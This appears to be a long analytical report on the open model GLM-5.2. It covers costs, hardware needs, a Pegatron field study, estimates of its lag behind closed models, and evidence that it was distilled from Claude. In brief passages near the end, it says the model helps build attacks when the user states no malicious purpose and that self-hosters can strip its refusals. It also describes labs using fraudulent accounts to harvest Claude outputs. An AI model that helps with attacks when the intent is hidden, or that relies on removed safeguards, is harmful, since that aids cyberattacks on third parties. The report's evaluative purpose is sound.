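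Opus 4.8 costs 5.7 times as much as GLM-5.2 for output but only about 2.7 times as much for this job, because most of the spending is on cached input, for which Anthropic charges less than twice Z.ai's price.

With equal input, GLM-5.2's output costs as much as Opus 4.8's once it writes 25 / 4.40 = 5.7 times as many tokens, or about 142,000 here. Even then, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper overall because its input costs less. Extra steps are more likely to erase the savings, since each one sends the whole record again. If GLM-5.2 needed 91 steps for the job instead of 50, it would cost as much as Opus.

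Long agent sessions can remove an open model's price advantage. Peng and colleagues recorded a programmer's use of Opus over 28 days, which cost $8,785, with 99.3 per cent of the input coming from the cache. At GLM-5.2's list prices, the same tokens would have cost about $4,200. They would have cost even less with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer closed model whose cached input costs only $0.20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)*. The total comes to about $3,500 if Anthropic adds its usual 25 per cent for storing new input. Sonnet 5 scored 32 on the combined index in that comparison, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

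### Cost per finished task

Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task in the week GLM-5.2 came out. It divides the total cost of running a model on all the tests in its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks.

| Model and effort | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | 41,000 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | 16,000 | $0.99 |
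| GLM-5.2 (Max) | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | 37,000 | $0.04 |

GLM-5.2 cost about a quarter as much per task as Opus 4.8 and a little under half as much as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's output is almost seven times as expensive per token as GLM-5.2's, but it needs far fewer tokens. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 tokens per task, 37,000 of them for reasoning. GLM-5.1 used 26,000 tokens and cost $0.25 per task, so GLM-5.2 scored higher but cost nearly twice as much at the same list prices.

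DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a tenth as much as GLM-5.2, a wider gap than the one between their list prices. Its 37,000 output tokens account for about 3 cents of its 4-cent total, so the price of its cached input is probably very low.

These averages include short tasks such as exam questions, and agents' jobs can cost much more. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis says coding tasks with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 cost over $4 each. GLM-5.2's Kubernetes repair cost $7.32.

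Users can reduce GLM-5.2's bill by lowering its reasoning effort from Max to High. One Hacker News user said that High needed 2 to 2.5 times fewer tokens, with little loss of quality on most tasks. On the index tasks, that would save about 10 cents out of 46 if the input stayed the same. The programmer who spent $5 in half an hour was already using High, so the lower setting doesn't make the model cheap.

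Z.ai later made its models less wordy. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that on the company's private coding test, GLM-5.2 solved 23.4 per cent of tasks with about 96,000 output tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 at High effort solved 31.4 per cent with about 50,000. Both use the same base model, so much of GLM-5.2's wordiness must have come from the training that followed.

Z.ai also sells subscriptions. Morph listed them at $18, $72 and $160 a month in July, while Mowshowitz found plans from $10 in June. Neither starting price meets Lambert's condition of $5 a month. At per-token prices, $5 pays for about 11 of Artificial Analysis's tasks.

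### Was Theo Browne right?

On 21 June, Theo Browne, a developer who makes videos about programming, wrote that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, set to medium effort, were "cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2."

shayanspiel, in *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*, tried to refute this with a request in which every model reads 20,000 tokens, 70 per cent of them cached, and writes 5,000. At list prices, that costs 3.4 cents with GLM-5.2, 16 cents with Opus 4.8 and 19 cents with GPT-5.5. (The page's own totals are higher and fit an output of 10,000 tokens.) But this assumes that every model writes the same amount, when Browne's objection was that GLM-5.2 writes much more. The page also discusses GLM-5.2 at medium effort, a setting it doesn't have.

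Artificial Analysis's June reports don't include costs for medium effort, but their other figures help estimate them. At its highest effort, GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 per task, of which $0.48 was for 16,000 output tokens and $0.51 was for input. Even if it wrote nothing at medium effort, it would still cost more than GLM-5.2's $0.46 unless it also read less. For Opus 4.8, output cost about $1.03 and input about $0.75.

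Both closed models might well process less input at medium effort, because an agent that thinks less may also take fewer steps. A Hacker News user found in Artificial Analysis's separate test of coding agents that GLM-5.1 cost twice as much as GPT-5.5 at medium and did about half as well. GLM-5.2 wasn't listed there yet. Browne may therefore have been right about GPT-5.5 for coding, but he was probably wrong about the cost of Opus 4.8 on the index, which would have to fall by about three-quarters for him to be right.

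The evidence for "smarter" is better, at least for GPT-5.5. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 4.7 at max on an older version of the index. On the June version, Opus 4.7 was three points ahead of GLM-5.2. But on GDPval-AA, a test of office work by agents, GLM-5.2 scored 1,524 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,514 at its highest effort, so GPT-5.5 at medium effort is unlikely to have beaten GLM-5.2 there.

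Browne also compared the closed models at medium with GLM-5.2 at Max. A fair comparison would include GLM-5.2 at High, which would probably cost about 35 cents per index task.

GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level for little more than three weeks before a closed model undercut it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported on 9 July that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three new OpenAI models, matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 and cost $0.21 per task.

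### Waiting and failed attempts

Browne added that users would wait longer for GLM-5.2. At the 103 tokens per second given in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, 43,000 tokens take about seven minutes. Artificial Analysis measured 6.4 minutes per task for Opus 4.8 and 3.7 for GPT-5.5. Speed depends heavily on the host, though. Peng and colleagues cite 215 tokens per second for hosted GLM-5.2 in July, which would cut the time to just over three minutes.

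If a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour watches the agent work, the 3.3 extra minutes cost $5.50, about ten times what GLM-5.2 saves over GPT-5.5 on the task. The delay costs nothing if the agent runs overnight.

Failed attempts can matter more. robonomics, in *Open Source Models*, argues that buyers should compare the full cost per successful task, because extra rounds can use up the savings on tokens. Suppose each attempt costs *c* for the model and *h* for a person to check the result, and succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get a success, so the cost per success is

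(*c* + *h*) / *p*

Based on Artificial Analysis's figures, the model cost per attempt, *c*, is $0.46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.78 for Opus 4.8. If checking each attempt takes 15 minutes at $35 an hour, it adds $8.75, bringing the totals to $9.21 and $10.53. GLM-5.2 is then cheaper per success only if it succeeds more than about 87 per cent as often as Opus 4.8 (9.21 / 10.53).

| Test | GLM-5.2's success rate as a share of Opus 4.8's | Cheaper per success |
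|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 95% | GLM-5.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 90% | GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSWE | 80% | Opus 4.8 |
| PortBench | 69% | Opus 4.8 |

If a computer can check the work for free, *h* is zero and the threshold falls to 26 per cent, which GLM-5.2 exceeds on all four tests. Its low price therefore matters most on jobs with reliable automatic checks, and much less when a person has to read every result.

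### Fitting the model into memory

To run GLM-5.2 privately, an organisation needs enough fast memory for all of its parameters. SemiAnalysis gives the exact number as 753,329,940,480. Z.ai publishes them as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,507 GB |
| 8 | 753 GB |
| 4 | 377 GB |

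The files are somewhat larger than the figure in the last line. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software has to round. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, the possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, and each block of 16 parameters shares an 8-bit scale. If the scale is 0.01, a parameter of 0.027 is 2.7 units, which rounds to 3, and the model uses 0.03 instead. The scales bring the average to 4.5 bits per parameter, or 424 GB in total. Some parts of the model stay at higher precision, and Nvidia's finished version takes about 465 GB.

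Some published figures are much too low. Morph repeats users' estimates of 176 to 180 GB for a 4-bit version, but 753 billion weights at 4 bits each occupy about 377 GB.

The machine also needs memory for each agent's record. GLM-5.2 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers, plus a smaller amount for its indexers. At 8 bits per number, a record that fills the window of about a million tokens takes about 50 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 GB, so a private machine can serve many short sessions at once but only a few very long ones.

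Using only 40 billion parameters per token makes the model much faster. To write each token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, which means reading 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter. If the memory delivers 1,000 GB per second, the model can write up to 50 tokens per second for a single user. A model that used all 753 billion parameters for every token would read 377 GB each time and write fewer than three tokens per second. The inactive parameters still take up memory, because the next token may need them and reading them from disk would be far too slow for most work.

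People have run the model on quite different machines:

| Machine | Format | What its users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Six Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards | 4-bit | 30.5 tokens per second |
| Four Nvidia B200 data-centre chips | 4-bit | About 185 tokens per second |
| Four AMD MI350X data-centre chips | 8-bit | About $150,000 with the server, for about eight requests at once |

The workstation result comes from a user called Leyten, whom Mowshowitz quotes, and the AMD estimate comes from Hacker News. A small company or a wealthy enthusiast could afford six workstation cards, but at 30.5 tokens per second, an average Artificial Analysis task at Max effort would take almost 24 minutes. That may be acceptable for overnight jobs, but it would be tiresome for someone waiting for the result.

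The effect of quantisation on quality is less clear. Nvidia reports almost no loss from its 4-bit version on standard tests, but small errors could add up over a long agent job. One Hacker News user considered 8-bit weights practically lossless but warned that compressing the cache to 8 bits as well could noticeably reduce quality.

### Two months at Pegatron

Peng, Lin and Lee of Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, compared Opus in the cloud with GLM on the company's own machines. They followed one developer, the paper's first author, through two 28-day periods of work on the same software. From 11 May to 7 June 2026, the developer used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8. From 8 June to 5 July, the developer used OpenCode, an open-source harness, with GLM-5.1 for the first days and then GLM-5.2. Opus and GLM both ran at their highest reasoning effort.

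The GLM models ran in NVFP4, with an 8-bit cache, on a large cluster of Nvidia chips that Pegatron's departments share. For the cost estimates, the researchers counted only the smallest part of the cluster that could hold GLM-5.2, which was four B200 chips with about 750 GB of memory in total.

They measured quality using commits, the sets of changes a programmer saves to a project. A commit counted as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug".

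| | Opus | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 246 | 367 |
| Lines of code added | 75,738 | 80,258 |
| Share of commits that were repairs | 45.9% | 74.9% |
| Repairs to syntax and data types | 2 | 20 |
| Repairs to misused libraries and interfaces | 3 | 29 |
| Repairs to logic | 61 | 196 |
| Repairs to tests and the testing system | 47 | 30 |
| Longest unbroken run of repairs | 18 | 58 |

With GLM, three in four commits were repairs, for a similar amount of new code. In one typical case, the agent wrote a program that used a network setting it should have ignored, so traffic between two internal services went through an external proxy. The code looked fine and failed only when it ran.

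Opus had larger changes to make, and large changes had a lower share of repairs in both periods, which could have exaggerated the gap. The researchers therefore compared changes of similar size:

| Size of change | Repairs with Opus | Repairs with GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 15.1% | 46.5% |
| Medium | 61.2% | 80.6% |
| Small | 63.4% | 86.9% |

After this adjustment, the odds that a commit was a repair were 3.6 times as high with GLM. The repair share fell only slightly with experience of the new set-up, from 77.6 per cent in GLM's first two weeks to 73.0 per cent in the next two, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

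These numbers don't isolate the effect of GLM-5.2, because the developer changed the model, harness, precision and hosting all at once. The researchers never ran an 8-bit or 16-bit version for comparison. Anthropic designs the Claude Code harness for its own models, while the OpenCode harness has to work with many. The results also combine GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2, although the weekly figures showed no sudden change when the developer switched.

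The researchers acknowledge that the developer knew what they were testing and wrote the commit messages they counted. Also, not every repair commit fixed a defect. Much of the repair work in the Opus period went into maintaining the testing system, so the raw figures may understate the difference in code quality. The study covered one developer and one project, with the models used in a fixed order, so it can't show how large the gap would be elsewhere. But it used real work on private code, which no model could have seen in training, and its findings fit GLM-5.2's weaker results on unfamiliar tests.

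### Who paid less at Pegatron?

The researchers priced the chips at $4 an hour each, about what cloud companies charged. They calculated the developer's bill both for all 672 hours in the 28 days and for 160 hours, a normal working month on a shared machine. For each repair, they added 15 minutes of labour at $35 an hour.

| | Opus, hosted | GLM, shared machine | GLM, machine for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
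| Model or machine | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, staff and space | – | $893 | $893 |
| Labour for repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

GLM cost 40 per cent less than Opus on a shared machine, but 44 per cent more if one developer had to pay for the whole thing. The shared price is a billing convention, since the agents ran day and night. The saving disappears if the developer's fair share exceeds about 405 hours, so the machine would need at least two equally busy users for GLM to cost less than Opus.

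Labour costs could also change the answer. GLM saved $5,332 on computing but needed 40.5 more hours of repairs, so it was cheaper on the shared machine only if a developer's time cost less than about $132 an hour. If each repair took half an hour instead of 15 minutes, that limit would fall to $66, and many American companies pay more than that.

The comparison depends heavily on how the developer used Opus. Claude Code sent an average of 480,000 tokens with every request, and cached input accounted for $7,601 of the $8,785 Opus total. Over the 28 days, Opus processed 17 times as many tokens as GLM for a similar amount of code. If the developer had halved the length of the records by clearing or summarising them more often, the Opus total would have fallen to about $5,970, almost the same as GLM on the shared machine. The researchers point out that a 45 per cent discount from Anthropic would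 also have eliminated the saving.

They also simulated a mixture of the two models. Sending only large changes (28 per cent of the commits) to Opus saved 26 per cent compared with using Opus for everything, but raised the repair share from 49 to 65 per cent. Using only GLM saved 35 per cent and raised the repair share to 73 per cent. Moving any commit to GLM saved money but added repairs, so no mixture was both as good as Opus and cheaper.

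### When private machines pay

The study leaves out a third option, renting GLM-5.2 from a host. During the GLM period, the developer's agent read 778 million cached tokens and 122 million new ones, and wrote 5 million. At Z.ai's list prices, that would have cost about $396, compared with $3,453 for the shared machine with its power, staff and space. If the repairs stayed the same, the total would have been about $2,800, less than half the cost of private GLM and less than a third of the cost of Opus. For this developer, keeping the data inside the company cost about $3,000 more every four weeks than renting would have.

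Private running looked cheap only because the researchers compared it with a very large Opus bill. To beat a hosted copy of the same model, an organisation needs far more use:

| Private machine | Cost per 28 days | Developers needed to match hosted GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four rented B200 chips | $10,752 | About 27 |
| A $150,000 server kept for three years, with power | About $4,660 | About 12 |
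| The same server, with an engineer at $3,125 a month | About $7,800 | About 20 |

The number of developers is the cost divided by $396, which assumes each is as active as the one at Pegatron. On the rented chips, 27 developers would use about 25 billion tokens every four weeks, most of them cached. The chips could probably handle this, because one developer's output for the 28 days took less than eight hours to generate at 185 tokens per second, and servers can process several requests at once.

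Finding enough work to fill the machine is harder. A Hacker News commenter compared the problem to earlier decisions about buying chips for image recognition. Most of a company's staff work at similar hours, so the machine has to be big enough for the afternoon peak but is mostly idle at night. Long-running agents could help, because a company can schedule large jobs for the evening. A company that has to meet strict rules on health data may find running the model privately cheaper than it appears in the table, because some hosts charge extra for compliance.

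The main reason to pay more for private machines is that the data isn't allowed to leave the organisation. At Pegatron, code and logs stayed on the internal network, which simplified compliance with data-protection rules. Some risk remained because projects from different departments passed through the same machines, so the company had to separate the departments' networks and control who could send requests. An organisation like this with enough work to share a machine among a few dozen people may pay little or nothing extra for privacy. A small law firm would pay much more per person and might do better with a smaller model.

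Other organisations fear that a supplier or a government could cut off their model, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June. They don't need to buy chips straight away. Artificial Analysis counted 15 companies hosting GLM-5.2 in December, so a customer who loses one can move to another. Keeping a copy of the weights requires only 1.5 terabytes of disk space. A company that wants to keep running the model even if every host disappears still has to buy the hardware in advance, because getting and installing it takes time, as one Hacker News user warned.

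## How many months behind the closed models was it?

GLM-5.2 was probably about six months behind the best closed models in general ability. Estimates made in mid-2026 range from about three to seven months, mostly because they compare it with different closed models on different kinds of work. Z.ai may have trained it partly on text written by Claude. If so, these estimates could understate the gap.

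### Finding the closest match

Most estimates count the months between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the closed model it most resembles. Lambert counted 204 days, or 6.8 months, from the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to the release of GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. He noted that this falls within the six-to-nine-month lag that many people estimate between American closed models and Chinese open ones.

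His figure is based on when open and closed models crossed one threshold. The true gap could be shorter if GLM-5.2 was better than Opus 4.5, because its closest match would then be a later closed model. The starting date is also debatable. He places the threshold around the start of 2026, and counting from 1 January gives 166 days, or 5.5 months.

Mowshowitz wrote that one could make a case for four to seven months, based on public release dates and only the core tasks that GLM-5.2 can do. He noted that this estimate ignores the model's lack of features such as vision, its weaker performance on unfamiliar work, the possibility that its development relied on Claude, and Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which were stronger than any Opus. Each of these exclusions makes the gap look shorter, so his range is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

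The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also put the gap at four to seven months, but only for hacking ability. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched one Claude model on short tasks and an older one on long tasks. The US government's CAISI tested a wider range of abilities and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Who compared | On what | Closest closed model | Gap |
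|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Its combined index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | About 3 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Maths, science, software and hacking | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Lambert | General agent work in Claude Code | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.8 months |
| AISI | A long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |

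The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, an Epoch AI analysis from before GLM-5.2's release, estimated abilities many times to allow for uncertainty. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those samples, which gave an average gap of four months. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher would have raised the average to six months.

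### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI's estimate is the most useful for general ability, because it covers several fields and the method is public. CAISI used 15 sets of test questions: three in maths, five in science and general knowledge, three in software and four in hacking. GLM-5.2's published results cover nine of these. None of the 15 sets covers office work, so the "overall" estimate mostly measures technical ability.

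A simple average of the scores would be misleading, since a point on an easy test means something different from a point on a hard one, and older models didn't take all the newer tests. CAISI instead used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

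*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models. Two models that took different tests can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' results link those tests.

CAISI rescales its charts so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds by the fourth root of ten, or 1.78. If the weaker model has a 50 per cent chance at a task, its odds are 1 and the stronger model's are 1.78, which gives the stronger model a chance of 1.78 / 2.78, or about 64 per cent.

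| Weaker model's chance | Chance with a 100-point lead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 94% |

The same lead adds 14 percentage points in the middle of the score range but only four at 90 per cent, which is why the models' results are close together on the easy maths tests.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, and GLM-5.2 fits that assumption badly. Converting the scores on individual tests into odds gives a rough idea of how far GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 led it on each:

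| Test | GPT-5.5's lead, in points | Opus 4.8's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 40 | 50 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software problems) | 60 | 140 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 120 | −10 |
| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 280 | 130 |

These figures are rougher than CAISI's, which account for each question's difficulty. Some of the variation is noise, especially on GPQA Diamond, where all three models score above 90 per cent and a few questions make a big difference. But GPT-5.5's lead on PortBench is far too large to be noise.

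CAISI shows a 95 per cent confidence interval around each model's position. Converting that interval to months requires knowing how fast the best closed models were improving. If they gained 30 points a month, an uncertainty of 45 points either way would equal a month and a half either way, and "six months" would mean anything from four and a half to seven and a half. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it makes little sense to argue over a difference of a few weeks.

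Some of CAISI's choices may have widened the gap a little. It gave each agent a fixed token limit in which output tokens counted most, so a model as wordy as GLM-5.2 could run out sooner than its rivals. It also turned off the closed models' outer safeguards when testing their abilities, so those models refused less often than the versions the public could use. CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's results on two tests, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap.

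### Which dates, and which tasks?

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the gap in coding very small. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Opus 4.6 came out 4.3 months before GLM-5.2 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*), so the gap on PortBench was longer than that.

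The gap tends to be longer on harder and longer tasks. AISI's own results show this, although AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, took the difference as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface yet generalise less well. People in the industry say such models lack "big model smell".

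All these estimates use public release dates, which probably favour open models. A closed developer may use a finished model internally, or show it to selected customers, for months before releasing it. Lambert had heard from several Chinese labs that they could upload a model's weights within hours of finishing its training, though he thought this had slowed a bit. If Anthropic had Opus 4.5 ready six weeks before release and Z.ai had GLM-5.2 ready one week before, Lambert's gap of 6.8 months would grow to about eight.

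The lag depends on whether the comparison includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but never opened to the general public. Mythos Preview scored 80.1 on PortBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 41.7. An estimate of how far Z.ai's research was behind Anthropic's has to include it, but an estimate of when ordinary users get a certain ability for free can leave it out.

Counting back to the closest match also doesn't measure how long open models will need to reach the newest closed ones. GLM-5.2 could match a closed model from six months earlier, while open models could still take a year to reach Fable 5. Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, told Elon Musk that open weights would reach Fable's level before the first quarter of 2027. Mowshowitz would have bet against Z.ai doing so by the end of 2026, though he wouldn't have been shocked if it did.

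### Did GLM-5.2 learn from Claude?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies commonly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude. Mowshowitz wrote that he would be greatly surprised if GLM-5.2 were not "heavily distilled from Claude Opus". He argued that it often identifies itself as Claude and has Claude's distinctive voice.

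The name a model gives itself is weak evidence. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers from MATS, an AI safety training programme, asked GLM-5.2 who it was without giving it any other instructions. It answered GLM all ten times. Kimi K3 answered Claude four times out of ten, but stopped doing so a few days later. When the researchers added a line telling each model that it was a different one, most went along with it. Many people ran GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, and these results suggest that the harness could explain a good deal of the confusion, though Mowshowitz thought it mostly didn't.

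Models also get their names wrong for other reasons. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model at least once. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to be ChatGPT on one occasion and DeepSeek on another. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes called itself Qwen, the name of Alibaba's models. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* attributes this mainly to stray text in the training data and sensitivity to the wording of the question. The web now contains a lot of text by and about Claude, so any new model will have been trained on some of it.

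The voice is somewhat better evidence. The MATS researchers counted typical phrases in answers to scenarios that tempted the models to lie:

| Share of answers with | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2, told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 12% | 42% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 11% | 61% |
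| Em dashes | 0% | 92% | 54% | 93% |

GLM-5.2 had learned something about how Claude talks, and used it more when told to be Claude. But it exaggerated, adopting one phrase and a punctuation mark that the real Claude hardly ever used in these scenarios, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a stereotype. They had picked the phrases by hand and didn't regard the result as proof of distillation.

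Another experiment makes the name a model gives itself even harder to interpret. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers fine-tuned open models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, after removing every answer that mentioned a model or a company. The fine-tuned models still often called themselves GPT or Claude. So a developer can't hide distillation just by deleting names from the training data, but a model might also pick up the identity from Claude-like text on the web. GLM-5.2's correct answer doesn't rule out distillation either, because a company can train its model to give the right name.

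The companies and governments that can see account records have better evidence than this. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Z.ai, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven labs based in China. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Zhipu, Z.ai's Chinese name, among the seven.

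According to Anthropic, such labs reach Claude through resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Some buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, and some have secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. They usually target coding, reasoning, and tool use, which are also GLM-5.2's strongest areas.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop, they named Z.ai as one of six Chinese companies that distilled American models and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry, responding to accusations about Kimi K3, had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press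 Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Z.ai doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the accusation against it.

Z.ai probably trained on some of Claude's output. Anthropic and the US government both named the company after examining the problem for months, and the model's style fits, though Anthropic is a competitor and the US is a rival of China. How much this contributed to GLM-5.2 is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, and they don't measure it for this model either.

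### How copying could hide part of the gap

Mowshowitz claims that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones. A plausible reason is that a lab can only collect Claude's answers to the questions it thinks to ask, and it is likely to ask about popular kinds of work. The distilled model then learns what Claude does in those cases, but may not acquire whatever lets Claude handle the rest. If the benchmarks resemble the lab's questions, the distilled model will match a newer Claude model on them than it would in general use, and the gap in months will look too short.

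But Mowshowitz cites no research for the claim, and GLM-5.2's scores can't confirm it. The model did worse on PortBench than on familiar tests, but training aimed at benchmarks would have the same effect, and so would a weaker base model, which is roughly what Clark suspects. To separate these explanations, researchers could take two copies of one base model and train the first on Claude's answers and the second on its own graded attempts. Once both copies scored equally on public tests, an unpublished test would show whether the first generalised worse.

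Distillation could also hide the gap in a way unrelated to test scores. Suppose a lab would need 12 months to develop an ability by itself, but only five if it can learn from a closed model that already has it. While copying works, the measured gap is five months. If the closed developer then withholds its best model or blocks the lab's accounts, the gap starts to grow towards 12 months, even though the lab is no worse at research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related argument in April, saying that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at stopping distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

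Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly blocked Moonshot's access to their models, and Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). According to the same article, Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was running late. That would fit a lab that had lost access to the model it was distilling, but AI models are late for many reasons.

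None of this changes what GLM-5.2 can do today, so it matters less for choosing a model than for predicting whether the next open model will arrive on time.

### Did the gap narrow afterwards?

The gap had probably narrowed before GLM-5.2, at least in hacking, where AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, in July, was the first chance to see whether the trend would continue. The only official estimate for it on CAISI's scale is limited to hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the best American models. On ExploitBench, a test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. By the same rough conversion as before, that is a lead of about 70 points.

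That lead is uncertain, because the estimate of Kimi K3's ability rests on this one test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's earlier assessment, and the difference between its two scores is worth about 25 points by itself. Kimi K3 also scored below GPT-5.5, a model from April that scored 40.7 per cent in the earlier assessment. If the two sets of results are comparable, Kimi K3 was at least three months behind in this skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the new results as consistent with the existing range of four to seven months.

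Opinions differed widely on capabilities other than hacking. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Clark thought Moonshot might have tuned the model to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought Moonshot was less far behind in the later stages of training than in the first.

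He added that this was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now". If closed models gain 30 points a month, a lead of 180 points equals six months. If they speed up to 60 points a month and their lead grows to 240 points, the gap falls to four months, even though the open model is further behind in ability. Kimi K3 may well have shortened the gap in months, but these estimates don't show that it narrowed the gap in ability.

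## What did its strength mean for safety and for control of open models?

When GLM-5.2 came out, it was the best open model at hacking, though well behind the strongest closed ones. It refused openly malicious requests but would help build attacks if the user didn't state a malicious purpose, and anyone running their own copy could remove the refusals. The case for restricting open models grew stronger in August, when Z.ai showed how much better the same model could get at hacking with more training.

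### Lambert's worry

In his June post on Interconnects, Lambert noted that the US government considered Mythos-class models unsafe to release, while Chinese companies kept improving models that anyone can download. He didn't know how good GLM-5.2 was at hacking, but he was sure that hacking ability rises with coding ability. He thought that if nothing changed, the government might one day decide that a Chinese open model was unsafe for the public.

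On the day he published, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically speeding up cyberattacks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

It makes sense that the two skills improve together. An agent looking for security flaws has to read unfamiliar code, guess what might break it, run a test and learn from the result, which is also how programmers debug. CAISI's scores from July fit this. PortBench is its unpublished programming test, and the other two measure hacking:

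| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |

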